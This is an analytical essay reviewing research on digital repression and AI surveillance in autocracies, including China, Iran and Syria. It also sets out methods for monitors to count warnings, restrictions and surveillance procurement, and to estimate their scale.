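*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) tests whether digital repression reduces or increases state violence. Violence should fall if digital repression prevents protests, because the government then has fewer crowds to beat, but it should rise if digital repression helps police find the people they want to arrest and torture.

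One study measured digital repression with an index of six V-Dem expert ratings, which cover the censorship, monitoring and shutdown of social media, the filtering and shutdown of the internet, and state-controlled alternatives to social media. It compared each dictatorship with itself over time from 2001 to 2017. When the index rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the probability of a protest the next year was 4 to 6 percentage points lower. The baseline probability was 58 per cent, so most dictatorships that tightened control online still faced protests.

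The index and V-Dem's measure of torture and political killings rose together from year to year in all five versions of the test, including one that excluded years of civil war. Egypt illustrates how this could work. Its government reportedly installed software on dissidents' phones, read their messages, and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

V-Dem's experts supplied both measures, which is a weakness because an expert who becomes more pessimistic about a country may lower its scores for censorship and torture in the same year. That would produce the correlation even if the country had not changed. Frantz and colleagues ran a check with Fariss's scores, which do not come from V-Dem's experts. The index also includes internet shutdowns, which are crude and highly visible. A government that cuts off the internet while its police attack a crowd will score badly on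 both measures, but such a case is poor evidence about a government that sends text messages.

The result conflicts with Guriev and Treisman less directly than it seems to, because the two studies cover different spans of time. A dictator who tightens control online this year may also torture more people, even if each generation of dictators kills fewer people than the one before.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) has better evidence about technology because it follows the rollout of one surveillance programme, China's Golden Shield Project, which reached different places at different times. The first phase gave local police population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at stations and hotels. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The second phase added networks of street cameras.

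Xu used data on about 3,000 counties and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in counties that received a system with the change in those that did not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, but assumes that they would otherwise have followed parallel trends. After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 11.6 per cent more in counties with a completed system. A second method, which controls for the previous year's spending, gives 3.6 per cent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

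For the second phase, Xu counted political prisoners in a database kept by a US congressional commission. The 660 counties that piloted the cameras each had about 0.1 more prisoners per year than they would otherwise have had. This is a large increase relative to the county average of 0.13, but it adds up to only roughly 60 extra recorded prisoners a year across all 660 counties, in a country of more than a billion people. Arrests did accompany surveillance, but a monitor who looked only at the national total could easily have mistaken the increase for noise.

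The difference had also disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests the police might have arrested most of the activists by then, or people might have learned to hide from the cameras, but could not test either explanation. A researcher who first compared counties with and without cameras in 2017 would have missed the earlier difference.

In Xu's study, surveillance replaced welfare spending rather than arrests. Counties with the first-phase system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than the comparison predicts, and about 31 million yuan less on welfare. Xu argues that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep everybody fairly content, whereas one that can identify them can arrest a few people and spend less on the rest. Local budgets may therefore show a change that is barely visible in arrest totals, although police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime.

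The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied a much more violent setting, the Syrian civil war. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) compares regions and periods where the government allowed internet access with those where it restricted access. When people were online, the government could spy on them and choose its victims, and a larger share of its violence was targeted than when it cut access and lost that information. In early results from Gohdes (2014), about one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access.

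These are shares of the killings, so they do not show whether surveillance raised or lowered the total. The government also decided where to cut access, and it may have done so in places it was about to attack anyway. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, Gohdes summarises a later book based on a database of state violence from 2011 to 2015. The brief reports that large shutdowns coincided with military offensives, and that digital surveillance mattered less where the government had soldiers or informers on the ground.

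Together, these studies make it unlikely that digital control simply removes the need for arrests. They give less support for relying on arrest counts, since the increase Xu found was small and temporary. Xu's data and those of Frantz and colleagues end in 2017, and Gohdes's Syrian data end in 2015. The findings are therefore mostly about cameras, filters and shutdowns, and cannot establish what current AI does.

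### How many innocent people a prediction catches

Targeted repression requires the police to know whom to target. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI cannot identify these targets across a whole population without a great many mistakes. Software that predicts who is dangerous produces a probability, and somebody has to choose how high it must be before the police act. With a lower threshold, the police catch more opponents but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Preventiveness involves the same choice, applied to protests instead of people.

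The mistakes are numerous because opponents are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real opponent, so a city of one million has 100 of them. The police test everyone with software that flags 99 per cent of opponents and clears 99 per cent of everybody else. It will flag 99 opponents, along with 1 per cent of the other 999,900 residents, which is 9,999 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,098 people flagged is an opponent.

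Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Better accuracy could change it. Software that was 99.99 per cent accurate in both directions would flag 100 opponents and only 100 other people. Their stronger argument is that governments will struggle to reach such accuracy, because people change their habits once they know what the software looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) supports this argument, reporting an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which AI became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, because frightened people leave less useful data to train it on. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people reveal what they really think and a government most needs to know it.

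Whether these errors constrain a state depends on what it does to the people on the list. Arresting all 10,098 would fill the city's cells and anger thousands of families who had done nothing. Checking each case first would take 30 officers about a month, at half an hour per case. The state could instead send everyone on the list a text message at almost no cost.

Warnings that are easy to send can also deter people despite the false alarms. What matters to a resident deciding whether to join the opposition is how much joining raises her chance of getting a warning, not what share of warnings go to the wrong people. In the example, joining would raise her chance from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, which is a strong reason to stay out, even though almost everyone who receives a warning is innocent.

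The problem shrinks further when police look for acts instead of hidden intentions. Perhaps 50,000 people in the city share a critical post in a given month. The same software would then be right most of the time:

| What the police look for | Number in a city of one million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare threats | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
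| Real opponents | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| People who shared a critical post | 50,000 | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |

When low-intensity correction, such as a warning, is enough to stop most people, the police can save arrests for the few who carry on. A city policed this way might issue 59,000 warnings and make a few dozen arrests, so the number of arrests would give almost no idea of the scale of repression.

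Even errors that lead only to a warning add up. If the software tests everyone each month and its mistakes are independent, about 11 per cent of innocent residents will have received at least one warning after a year, and about 45 per cent after five years. By then, many people will have learned that good behaviour does not protect them, which weakens their reason to behave. In practice, the same people would probably receive most of the false alarms, so fewer residents would be affected, but those residents would have more cause for anger.

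Heavier penalties bring this point much closer. During the pandemic, China's health-code apps could confine people to their homes or bar them from travelling. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that wrongful red codes added to the anger behind the protests of November 2022. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned codes red on purpose to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest. People with red codes could not easily tell this kind of abuse from a prediction error.

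People may also eventually ignore warnings if the state only ever sends messages. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue from evidence in China that surveillance makes people comply in everyday matters without direct coercion, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

### Who carries out the penalty

If a warning needs a heavier penalty behind it, someone usually has to impose that penalty. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing": AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still depend on coercion, and the people they employ to coerce others can shirk, defect or disobey.

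The argument that repression requires loyal people is strongest for arrests and shootings. In Xu's account of the ticketing system, software identifies the petitioner, but an officer still has to go to the station, and he may be tired, sympathetic or open to a bribe. The argument applies less to penalties software can impose by itself, such as suspending an account or refusing to sell a ticket. An official who would refuse to fire on a crowd might still approve a list of blocked passengers. Automation therefore reduces the number of loyal people a government needs on an ordinary day, but it helps less when thousands of people ignore the messages and go out together.

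China has invested heavily in surveillance but still relies on many people to enforce its rules, including neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also notes that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, has found that incidents have kept rising as digital control has deepened. This counts against any claim that surveillance has ended protest in China. It does not show that surveillance has failed, because monitors may have become better at finding protests and, as the paper acknowledges, there might have been many more protests without surveillance.

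### Iran in January 2026

Iran faced an uprising despite its cameras, digital warnings and large security apparatus. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the authorities installed AI-equipped street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. Women kept defying the rules, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979, and security forces fired live ammunition at them.

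Forces in Iran killed thousands of protesters within two days, Andres Ilves wrote for the broadcaster Alhurra in *Six Months Later* (2026). The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, 2026). The mission found killings on a "shocking scale" in every province, Radio Farda reported in Persian in *UN Fact-Finding Committee*.

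The exact toll is much less certain. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it "may have exceeded thirty thousand", but they mention this figure in passing in an article about AI, and it is not a casualty count. Novak (2026) wrote in July, in *Six Months After Iran's January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll*, that the number was still unresolved. Novak's outlet, Iran News Update, is hostile to the government and has little reason to play down the killing. Researchers can safely record that thousands died, but should treat 30,000 as a possibility rather than a central estimate. The long internet shutdown that followed will have made counting harder. Gohdes's brief describes Iran's November 2019 shutdown as part of an effort to cover up violence by the security forces.

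Iran is a counterexample to the simplest version of replacement, in which a government with digital control no longer needs to kill. It is a weaker test of Guriev and Treisman's theory, whose main examples are governments that worked hard to look competent and democratic, such as Lee's Singapore and Viktor Orbán's Hungary. Iran's cameras also provide little evidence about prediction, because they were used to recognise uncovered hair. Software that identifies one woman on a street is of limited use against millions of people, since no police force could visit them all. Surveillance may also have prevented smaller protests in earlier years.

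The killings are more consistent with digital control accompanying violence than replacing it, and the combination of a shutdown with indiscriminate violence resembles what Gohdes found in Syria. They could also fit a third possibility, in which a government relies on surveillance and warnings while these work and turns to mass violence when they fail. Digital control would then appear to have replaced violence for years at a time. In Iran, enough of the security forces obeyed orders to shoot that enforcement held. A low death toll in a quiet year is therefore poor evidence that a government has given up violence, and monitors who wait for deaths to rise will detect the change only after the shooting has started.

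## Counting warnings, restrictions and other small corrections

Monitors can count the small acts themselves instead of waiting for deaths. Most existing datasets leave out acts as minor as a text message or a refused train ticket, so monitors will usually have to build their own. Sometimes the authorities publish useful figures. Iran's police announced how many warnings they had sent over women's headscarves, and a Communist Party disciplinary body in China published the number of bank customers whose travel officials had restricted. Most small acts leave much less evidence than these did.

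### What goes in a record

The simplest unit to count is one act by the authorities towards one person at one time. The act may be a contact, such as a text message or a police visit; a restriction, such as a blocked journey; or the withdrawal of a benefit, such as a university place. A woman who receives a warning in May and loses her car in June has two records, linked by a code that replaces her name. With only one record per person, researchers could not see the order of events or whether penalties escalated.

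An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person contacted | 0417, the car's registered owner |
| Intended target | 0418, his daughter, who was driving |
| Act, date and time | Text message, 3 May, 14:10 |
| Sender | Police |
| Behaviour cited | No headscarf in a car |
| Penalty threatened | Impoundment |
| Penalty imposed | None so far |
| Earlier acts | One text message, 11 April |
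| Grounds for calling it political | Stated in the message |
| Evidence | Screenshot from the owner |

The person contacted and the intended target need separate fields because the authorities often reach the target through a relative or an employer. Threats and penalties also need separate fields, or a warning about impoundment will be counted as an impounded car.

Repeated contacts cause the most confusion, so a dataset should report both the number of acts and the number of people they reach. Suppose police send 10,000 warnings in each of two years. In the first year, 4,000 people get one warning, 1,500 get two and 1,000 get three, so the police reach 6,500 people. In the second year, 2,500 people get four each. The police have shifted from light pressure on many people to heavier pressure on fewer, which the number of warnings alone would not show. Two copies of a message about the same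 incident count as one act, but a message about a new incident counts as a new act, even if it arrives an hour later.

### Messages, cars and women in Iran

In April 2023, Iranian police began texting the owners of cars in which cameras had caught a woman without a headscarf. On 14 June, a police spokesman gave totals for the first two months. The National (2023) reported more than 991,000 warnings. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2023) lists the harsher measures: 133,174 messages ordering owners to keep a car off the road for a set period, 2,000 confiscated cars, and more than 4,000 "repeat offenders" whose cases went to the judiciary. Police confiscated about one car for every 500 warnings, so a monitor who counted only confiscated cars would have seen very little of the campaign.

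The police had a reason to exaggerate, since a large number frightens other drivers. They also counted messages, not women. Amnesty wrote in July that more than a million women had received warnings, but some will have received several, and the message goes to the car's registered owner, whoever was driving. The Alliance of Iranian Women's *With hijab warnings via text, Iran expands digital surveillance on women* (2025) reports that many male owners say no woman was in the car on the date in question.

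Amnesty International (2024) reviewed screenshots of 60 messages that the authorities had sent to 22 people, or 2.7 each. At that rate, 991,000 messages would have reached about 363,000 people. The real number was probably higher, because the screenshots covered a year while the 991,000 messages covered two months, and someone with five warnings is more likely to contact Amnesty than someone with one.

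The number of orders also differs from the number of penalties. By early 2024, official announcements implied that the police had ordered the confiscation of hundreds of thousands of vehicles, while Amnesty estimated that tens of thousands of women had lost their cars. Amnesty's interviews with 46 people help explain how an order became a penalty. Police stopped women on busy roads, checked their number plates and impounded the cars their system had marked. In many cases they released a car after 15 to 30 days, once someone had paid the fees and signed a promise that the women would cover their hair. Signing the promise is also a small act, and it leaves a document.

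Interviews cannot establish the scale of such a campaign. Amnesty learned of 16 people in seven provinces whom the authorities had prosecuted over their dress, but the police chief of Qom province mentioned 1,986 criminal cases there in under a year. The authorities publish no statistics on these prosecutions, so Amnesty treats his remark as a sign of how much goes unreported.

Iran's police system records most of the data a researcher would want. The Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns* quotes the findings of UN investigators who obtained Nazer, a police app for reporting uncovered women in vehicles. Users can enter the place, date, time and number plate, and the app triggers a text message to the vehicle's owner. The origin of a later wave of messages to women on foot is less clear. NIAC's *SMS Hijab Policing Escalates in Iran* reports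 that they came from a body for "promoting virtue", whose national office would not explain how it had obtained people's phone numbers. A dataset that covered only the police would have missed these messages.

Published totals are easy to misuse. HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists, counted 30,642 confrontations between law enforcement and women over "improper hijab" in 2024, according to Ava Today. That is about 3 per cent of the number of text messages police claimed to have sent in two months of 2023, but the two figures count different things, so the gap doesn't show that enforcement fell. Totals also depend on their sources. HRANA's *2025 Annual Statistical Report of Human Rights Conditions in Iran* (2025) draws on 10,826 reports from 122 sources, and 24 per cent of those reports came from official or government-affiliated outlets. If officials stopped publicising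 enforcement, HRANA's totals could fall even if enforcement stayed the same.

Enforcement later eased. The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) reported that by September 2026 women in Tehran were sitting at outdoor cafes with their hair uncovered, and that leaders feared a clampdown would set off protests. Warnings can fall because people have given in or because the authorities have. To tell which, researchers also need to count the behaviour that the warnings are meant to stop, perhaps by counting women with uncovered hair on the same street each month. In Tehran, it was obvious that the authorities had given in. Even so, Iran International's *Iran arrests several in hijab crackdown on popular Tehran street* (2026) described arrests in November of people accused of encouraging women to defy the rules, after the authorities had closed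 businesses in the area. A dataset limited to messages about drivers would have missed these arrests and closures.

### Deciding whether an act is political

Iran's messages state their purpose, but in Henan province in 2022, the authorities had an innocent explanation for restricting people's travel. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings, and some customers were travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest or try to withdraw their money. In June, their Covid health codes turned red, which barred them from public transport. One district's epidemic office said this had happened only to people who had failed to report their arrival three days in advance, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022).

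A coder could not have rejected that explanation by looking at one depositor's phone, but could have done so by comparing cases. If the rule about arrivals had been the cause, other people who reported late would also have had red codes, and depositors who had not yet reached the city would not. But the codes of people outside Zhengzhou had turned red as well.

After depositors complained online and to journalists, Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities opened an inquiry and within a week had punished five people, China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports. Phoebe Zhang of the South China Morning Post attributes the total of 1,317 people with red codes to the discipline commission's own statement. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that 446 of them got red codes when they scanned certain site codes.

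The political scientist Patricia Thornton writes that 1,317 depositors "reported" irregular codes, which would make the commission's figure a count of complaints and therefore a minimum. If the commission took it from the health-code system, it would include people who never complained. The figure also excludes later cases. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that more depositors had red codes three weeks after the inquiry, and that many said theirs turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline. Thornton also describes police and men in white shirts beating depositors at a large protest that summer, and an event dataset could easily include those beatings but omit the codes.

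Researchers can grade the motive in each record as *stated* if the authorities admit it, *inferred* if a comparison supports it, and *unclear* otherwise. The Henan records would have moved from inferred to stated in about a week. Researchers can then publish one total for stated cases and another that adds the inferred ones, so readers can see how much of the count depends on judgement.

A government's motive is harder to establish when the target really did break a law. *Disguised Repression* (Pan, Xu and Xu, 2026) studies governments that charge critics with crimes unrelated to their activism, such as tax evasion or soliciting prostitutes. It argues that governments usually prefer real offences because critics can expose invented ones. Tax evasion is common among Chinese entrepreneurs and is punished unevenly, so the authorities can often find a real offence to charge them with.

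Pan and colleagues searched Chinese and English media for people whom police had arrested before or during China's 2013 crackdown on online critics. They found 28, of whom 11 faced non-political charges and 17 faced political charges or no explained charge. They classify cases by the type of charge, not the apparent motive, which makes the coding easier to repeat but still requires judgement. Four of the 11 non-political cases involved libel, false accusation or profiting from rumours, and a coder who regarded these as offences of speech would count 7 non-political cases and 21 others. One activist, Xu Zhiyong, appears with four arrest dates, so the 28 people account for 31 arrests. The list covers the most prominent cases, so it doesn't measure how many less famous people faced the same treatment.

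Disguised charges also weaken the complaints on which monitors rely, because a critic who loses sympathisers has fewer people to report what happened to him. Pan and colleagues examined posts about the critics on Weibo, a Chinese social network. After the arrests, the supportive share of posts about critics with non-political charges fell from 40 to 28 per cent, and the hostile share rose from 16 to 51 per cent. For critics with political charges, the supportive share rose from 42 to 58 per cent. Censorship could explain part of the difference, but in a survey experiment with 1,065 people in China, respondents who read that a critic had been jailed for a non-political crime also supported him less than those who read about a political one.

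Comparison can help here too, but only for groups. Suppose a city's tax office audits 2 per cent of business owners, but 30 of the 100 who signed a critical petition. That is about 28 more audits than the usual rate would produce. The excess needs an explanation even if all 30 owners had evaded tax, but nobody can tell from these figures which audits make it up.

Some cases will stay uncertain. In April 2026 a court in Zhejiang began trying Huang Yizi, the pastor of an unregistered church, for "illegal business operations", reportedly over audio players that contained his sermons. Dui Hua's *Student Sentenced to Six Years After Returning to China* connects the case to China's use of economic charges against religious activity. The charge is economic, but distributing sermons is part of a pastor's work, so the case fits neither of Pan and colleagues' categories well. Coders could reasonably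 grade the motive as inferred and record the charge in a separate field.

### Calls, visits and welfare in China

A phone call usually leaves the target with only an entry in a call log. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Chinese authorities detained or pressured some participants after the November 2022 protests against Covid controls. There is no public total of police calls and visits to compare with Iran's text messages. Much of the pressure also goes through other people. Pan and colleagues cite research by Yanhua Deng and Kevin O'Brien (2013) on officials who use relatives and friends to persuade activists to stop. Such case studies explain how the pressure works but don't show how common it is.

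Researchers can ask people at risk to record each call on the same day, noting the time, the number, the caller's stated employer and what the caller wanted. If an activist's mother receives a visit about him, the record should include identifying codes for both of them. The dataset should count three visits to her about him as three acts against one target.

Welfare can give officials a harmless-looking reason to visit people. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), Jennifer Pan argues that Chinese officials turned Dibao, the country's main cash benefit for the poor, into a tool of surveillance. Local officials gave it to people they wanted to watch, such as former prisoners, and then had a reason to keep visiting them. Pan's evidence includes interviews and data on how the programme operated. There is no national count of people watched in this way, and the number of Dibao recipients would be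 a very weak substitute, since most of them receive it simply because they are poor.

A small correction can come with a payment, contrary to the usual assumption that it takes something away. A dataset of withdrawn benefits will omit such cases. A better record would include visits to the recipient and any condition attached to the payment. Researchers could then check whether recipients with a political history get more visits than equally poor neighbours without one.

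### Comparing the sources

No source covers all of these acts, and each has a different bias.

| Source | Good for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | New tactics, within days | Frightened people, and people who blame a technical fault |
| Court and administrative records | Large totals, dates, legal grounds | Informal acts, and anything officials withhold |
| Help lines | Repeated contacts and what followed | Mild warnings, and people who do not know the number |
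| Household surveys | People who never complained | Rare acts, and respondents afraid to answer |
| Message archives | Exact wording, time and sender | Calls, visits and deleted messages |

Findings from court records depend heavily on how researchers chose the cases, even though such records look like the most solid of these sources. Amnesty International studied how Chinese courts treat human rights defenders and found that over 90 per cent of the cases it analysed relied on national security or public order provisions. In Pan and colleagues' list, 39 per cent of the critics faced non-political charges. Both figures can be right, because a human rights organisation will more easily recognise a defendant as a dissident when the charge is subversion than when it is tax evasion.

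Surveys are the only source in the table that samples people at random, but they can only measure common acts. If 1 per cent of adults have received a warning, a survey of 2,000 will find about 20 of them, and the margin of error will span roughly 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. In a country with 10 million adults, that means between 56,000 and 144,000 people, which is imprecise but useful. The Henan case involved 1,317 people in a province of nearly 100 million, so a survey of 2,000 would almost certainly have found none of them.

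An archive of screenshots is the easiest source to start with. Researchers should keep each screenshot's original file, sender's number and date, and compare the wording across recipients, because a forger is unlikely to match details that nobody has published. They should also expect to revise their totals for years. Titova and colleagues note that even in the United States and Japan, discriminatory police surveillance of potential dissidents became known only when classified documents leaked.

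### Estimating the total from two lists

When two organisations each collect cases, the overlap between their lists can show how many people both have missed. Suppose a help line has recorded 120 people who received police warnings in one city last year, and a legal charity has recorded 90. Thirty people are on both lists, so the lists contain 180 different people.

The help line's list includes 30 of the charity's 90 people, or one third. If the charity's people are typical of everyone who received a warning, then the help line has found about one third of everyone, and the total is three times 120:

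estimated total = 120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360

About 180 people are therefore on neither list. Allowing for chance alone, a standard formula gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 270 to 440 for the total, and the range would be much wider if only five people were on both lists.

The calculation needs accurate matching and two lists that cover the same city, period and kind of act. If misspelled names cause 10 of the 30 matches to be missed, the estimate rises to 540. Phone numbers match better than names, but a list of people whom the police have warned is dangerous to share. The organisations need to scramble the numbers using a secret key as well as a standard public formula. With the formula alone, anyone who had the list could scramble every possible phone number and look for matches.

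The most serious problem is that being on one list often makes a person more likely to be on the other. Suppose 360 people received warnings, but the help line refers many of its callers to the charity. The lists still have 120 and 90 people, but now 60 are on both. The estimate becomes 120 × 90 ÷ 60, or 180, which is half the true number. The estimate is too high when people go to one organisation instead of both. With an overlap of only 10, it would be 1,080.

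The estimate can be too low even if there are no referrals and neither organisation does anything wrong. For example, 1,000 people might receive warnings, 100 of them activists. Each activist has a 60 per cent chance of being on each list, and each of the other 900 people has a 5 per cent chance. On average, each list will contain 105 people, and about 38 people will be on both, almost all of them activists. These figures give an estimate of 288 people warned, when the true number is 1,000.

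If researchers know who is an activist, they can estimate the numbers of activists and non-activists separately, which would on average bring the total back to about 1,000. But the estimate for the 900 non-activists would depend on an overlap of about two people, and one person more or fewer would change it by hundreds. A third list can reveal some kinds of dependence, since researchers can check whether people on the first two lists appear unusually often on the third. It cannot rule out a common cause, such as fear, that keeps the same people off all three.

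Some people may have no chance of being on any list. Suppose the police in the first example also warned 500 migrant workers who had never heard of either organisation and would not have dared to call. The lists would still have 120 and 90 people with 30 on both, and the estimate would still be 360, but the true total would be 860. Researchers could not detect this error from the two lists. They would have to look for such groups in other ways, for instance by asking in migrant neighbourhoods whether anyone has had a call from the police.

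### Penalties the target does not notice

When people never notice a penalty, reports and surveys miss everyone affected. A social media company may quietly show a critic's posts to fewer readers, or an official may reject her permit application without giving a reason. She may conclude that her posts were dull or her application was weak. She would then have no screenshot to send and no reason to call a help line, and if surveyed, she would sincerely answer that nobody had penalised her.

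If 5,000 people in the same city had lost readers in this way, the two lists would still produce an estimate of 360. A third or fourth list of complaints would not help, because a penalty gets onto such a list only if somebody notices it. Researchers would need the records of whoever imposed the penalty, or a test that compares how a system treats different accounts or applicants.

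## Tracing surveillance systems through contracts, code and leaked files

Governments seldom let outsiders read the records kept by those who hide posts or flag passengers. But anyone who runs a surveillance system has to buy it, connect it, pay for its upkeep and tell officials how to use it. This work leaves behind documents and software that researchers sometimes obtain.

The main danger is reading too much into one document. A contract for facial recognition shows that a police force ordered the software, but the force may never have switched it on, or may use it only to look for missing children. Linking the order to a fall in dissent takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

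| Step | Claim | Evidence that supports it | Weaker evidence people often use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | An agency ordered the system | Signed contract or award notice | Press release, call for bids |
| Installation | It works at a known place | Acceptance certificate, repair invoices, site visit | Number of cameras bought |
| Use | Officials ran it on real people | Search logs, match scores in case files, consistent testimony | Video footage in a case file |
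| Political use | They picked people for their dissent | Target lists, written orders, comparison of who gets flagged | One activist among those stopped |
| Effect | People protested or spoke less because of it | Comparison with similar places or periods without it | Fewer protests after the purchase |

Suppose 100 cities order a system, 80 get it working, police in 60 use it, and police in 20 of those use it against government critics. Reporting that "100 cities use AI against dissent" would overstate the number fivefold. Whether surveillance deters dissent depends only partly on these steps, because residents who think every camera can recognise them may stay at home even if none of the cameras can.

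### What each kind of document can prove

Procurement notices are the best evidence of a purchase. They usually list the buyer, supplier, product, price and date, and sometimes the technical requirements. A 2018 contract between a Chinese firm and a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province called for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people. The contract records what the police asked for, which may differ from what the firm delivered.

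Budgets are better for showing that a system is still running. Yearly payments for licences, repairs and data storage suggest that it is, while a single large payment followed by nothing may mean that it isn't. Most published budgets are not detailed enough to show this, because they combine surveillance with patrol cars and salaries in one line.

The value of a company document depends on whom the company wrote it for. A prospectus for investors carries legal risks that a sales brochure does not. When the Chinese facial recognition company MegVii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, its prospectus listed 103 software releases. Researchers found all 103 in the government's software register, which suggests that the register is fairly complete, at least for large firms.

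Leaked files can contain orders and target lists that agencies don't publish, but someone has to authenticate them, and they include only what the leaker chose to take. Court files connect a system to named people and dates, but they cover only people whom the police charged.

### Police contracts and unrest in China

The most ambitious use of procurement notices is in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper matched almost three million contracts that Chinese government bodies issued between 2013 and 2019 to a list of 7,837 facial recognition firms. This gave 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security agencies, most of which could be assigned to a prefecture, the level of government between a county and a province. The paper measured unrest using 9,267 events from 2014 to 2020 in GDELT, the automated news database. Only about a quarter of the events in an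 average prefecture were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott something.

They first examined whether police buy more facial recognition after unrest. Comparing each prefecture with itself over time, they found that a rise in unrest of one standard deviation was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in police AI contracts the next quarter. A booming city might have more unrest and more contracts without one causing the other, so they also used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. The same grievance can bring people out in one city while a thunderstorm keeps them indoors in another, and the storm should not otherwise affect what software the police buy. They used an algorithm to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day.

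The weather-based estimates in the main results are larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. But the method splits the data at random, and when Beraja and colleagues repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24. The finding that police buy after unrest seems reliable, but 0.2 to 0.25 is a safer estimate of the effect's size than 0.38.

Establishing whether the purchases reduce unrest is harder, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. The study therefore took weather that usually brings people out and tested whether it led to less unrest in prefectures where police had already bought more AI. Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, such weather produced about a quarter fewer extra events, though the estimate is only borderline significant in some versions of the analysis. The reduction was more than half where police had bought AI and high-resolution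 cameras together, while cameras alone made no difference.

Two other findings support the idea that the software itself mattered. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably does not reflect better-run prefectures buying more technology of every kind. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of them desk jobs, which suggests the departments were using the software.

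Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is not random, and a police force that buys a lot of software may also recruit informers or put pressure on newspapers. If it pressures newspapers, GDELT will record fewer events even if unrest has not fallen. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and that they get similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. They also found that neither past unrest nor police hiring explained the pattern. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These make up almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's contracts, so the analysis is a poor guide to the most heavily watched region in the country.

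The study uses purchase records to estimate an effect, but it has no data on how the purchases produced that effect. Police might have identified organisers and visited them, or people might have noticed the new equipment and stayed at home. The contracts cannot show which explanation is right, though the finding that cameras alone had no effect is some evidence against the second.

### Taking apart the Xinjiang app

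A surveillance system's software can show what officials were supposed to do with it. In Xinjiang, police run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Officials communicate with the platform through a phone app. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how the organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it, or work out what it does from its code and data.

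Cure53 generated dozens of the app's screens from its source code. Human Rights Watch showed them to a man who knew the app, and he recognised it. Procurement notices separately confirmed that the platform's supplier was a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor. Another CETC company had developed the app.

According to the code, the platform sent officers to investigate people for reasons that included:

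- using more electricity than normal;
- buying petrol for a car registered to somebody else;
- having a phone, identity card or vehicle that the system had lost track of;
- leaving their registered area, or staying abroad "for too long";
- being related to someone who had a new phone number.

The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. An officer investigating an electricity bill would choose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or farming, and then record whether the person needed further police investigation. For people picked out at checkpoints, the possible actions in the code were to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

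This is strong evidence of what the authorities considered suspicious in November 2017, when the developers published that version. It doesn't show how often anyone was investigated for an electricity bill, because Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so it saw only empty forms. Some of the menus hint at how officials used the app. Officers could record that a person had no identity card because they were undergoing "political education", and the app had a setting for collecting data inside the camps. Developers had little reason to add these options unless they expected officials to need them. Interviews with former residents provide more direct evidence. One man said that an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall a week after his release from detention, and that police advised him to stay away from public places.

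Source code can also mislead researchers. The app's source includes example cases invented by its developers, with names and identity numbers, which a researcher could easily publish as real victims. It also includes code from Face++, a large Chinese company, for logging in by facial recognition. Human Rights Watch found that this code did not work, and the company said it had no relationship with the platform. A researcher who only searched the code for company names could have wrongly reported that Face++ supplied a working part of the system.

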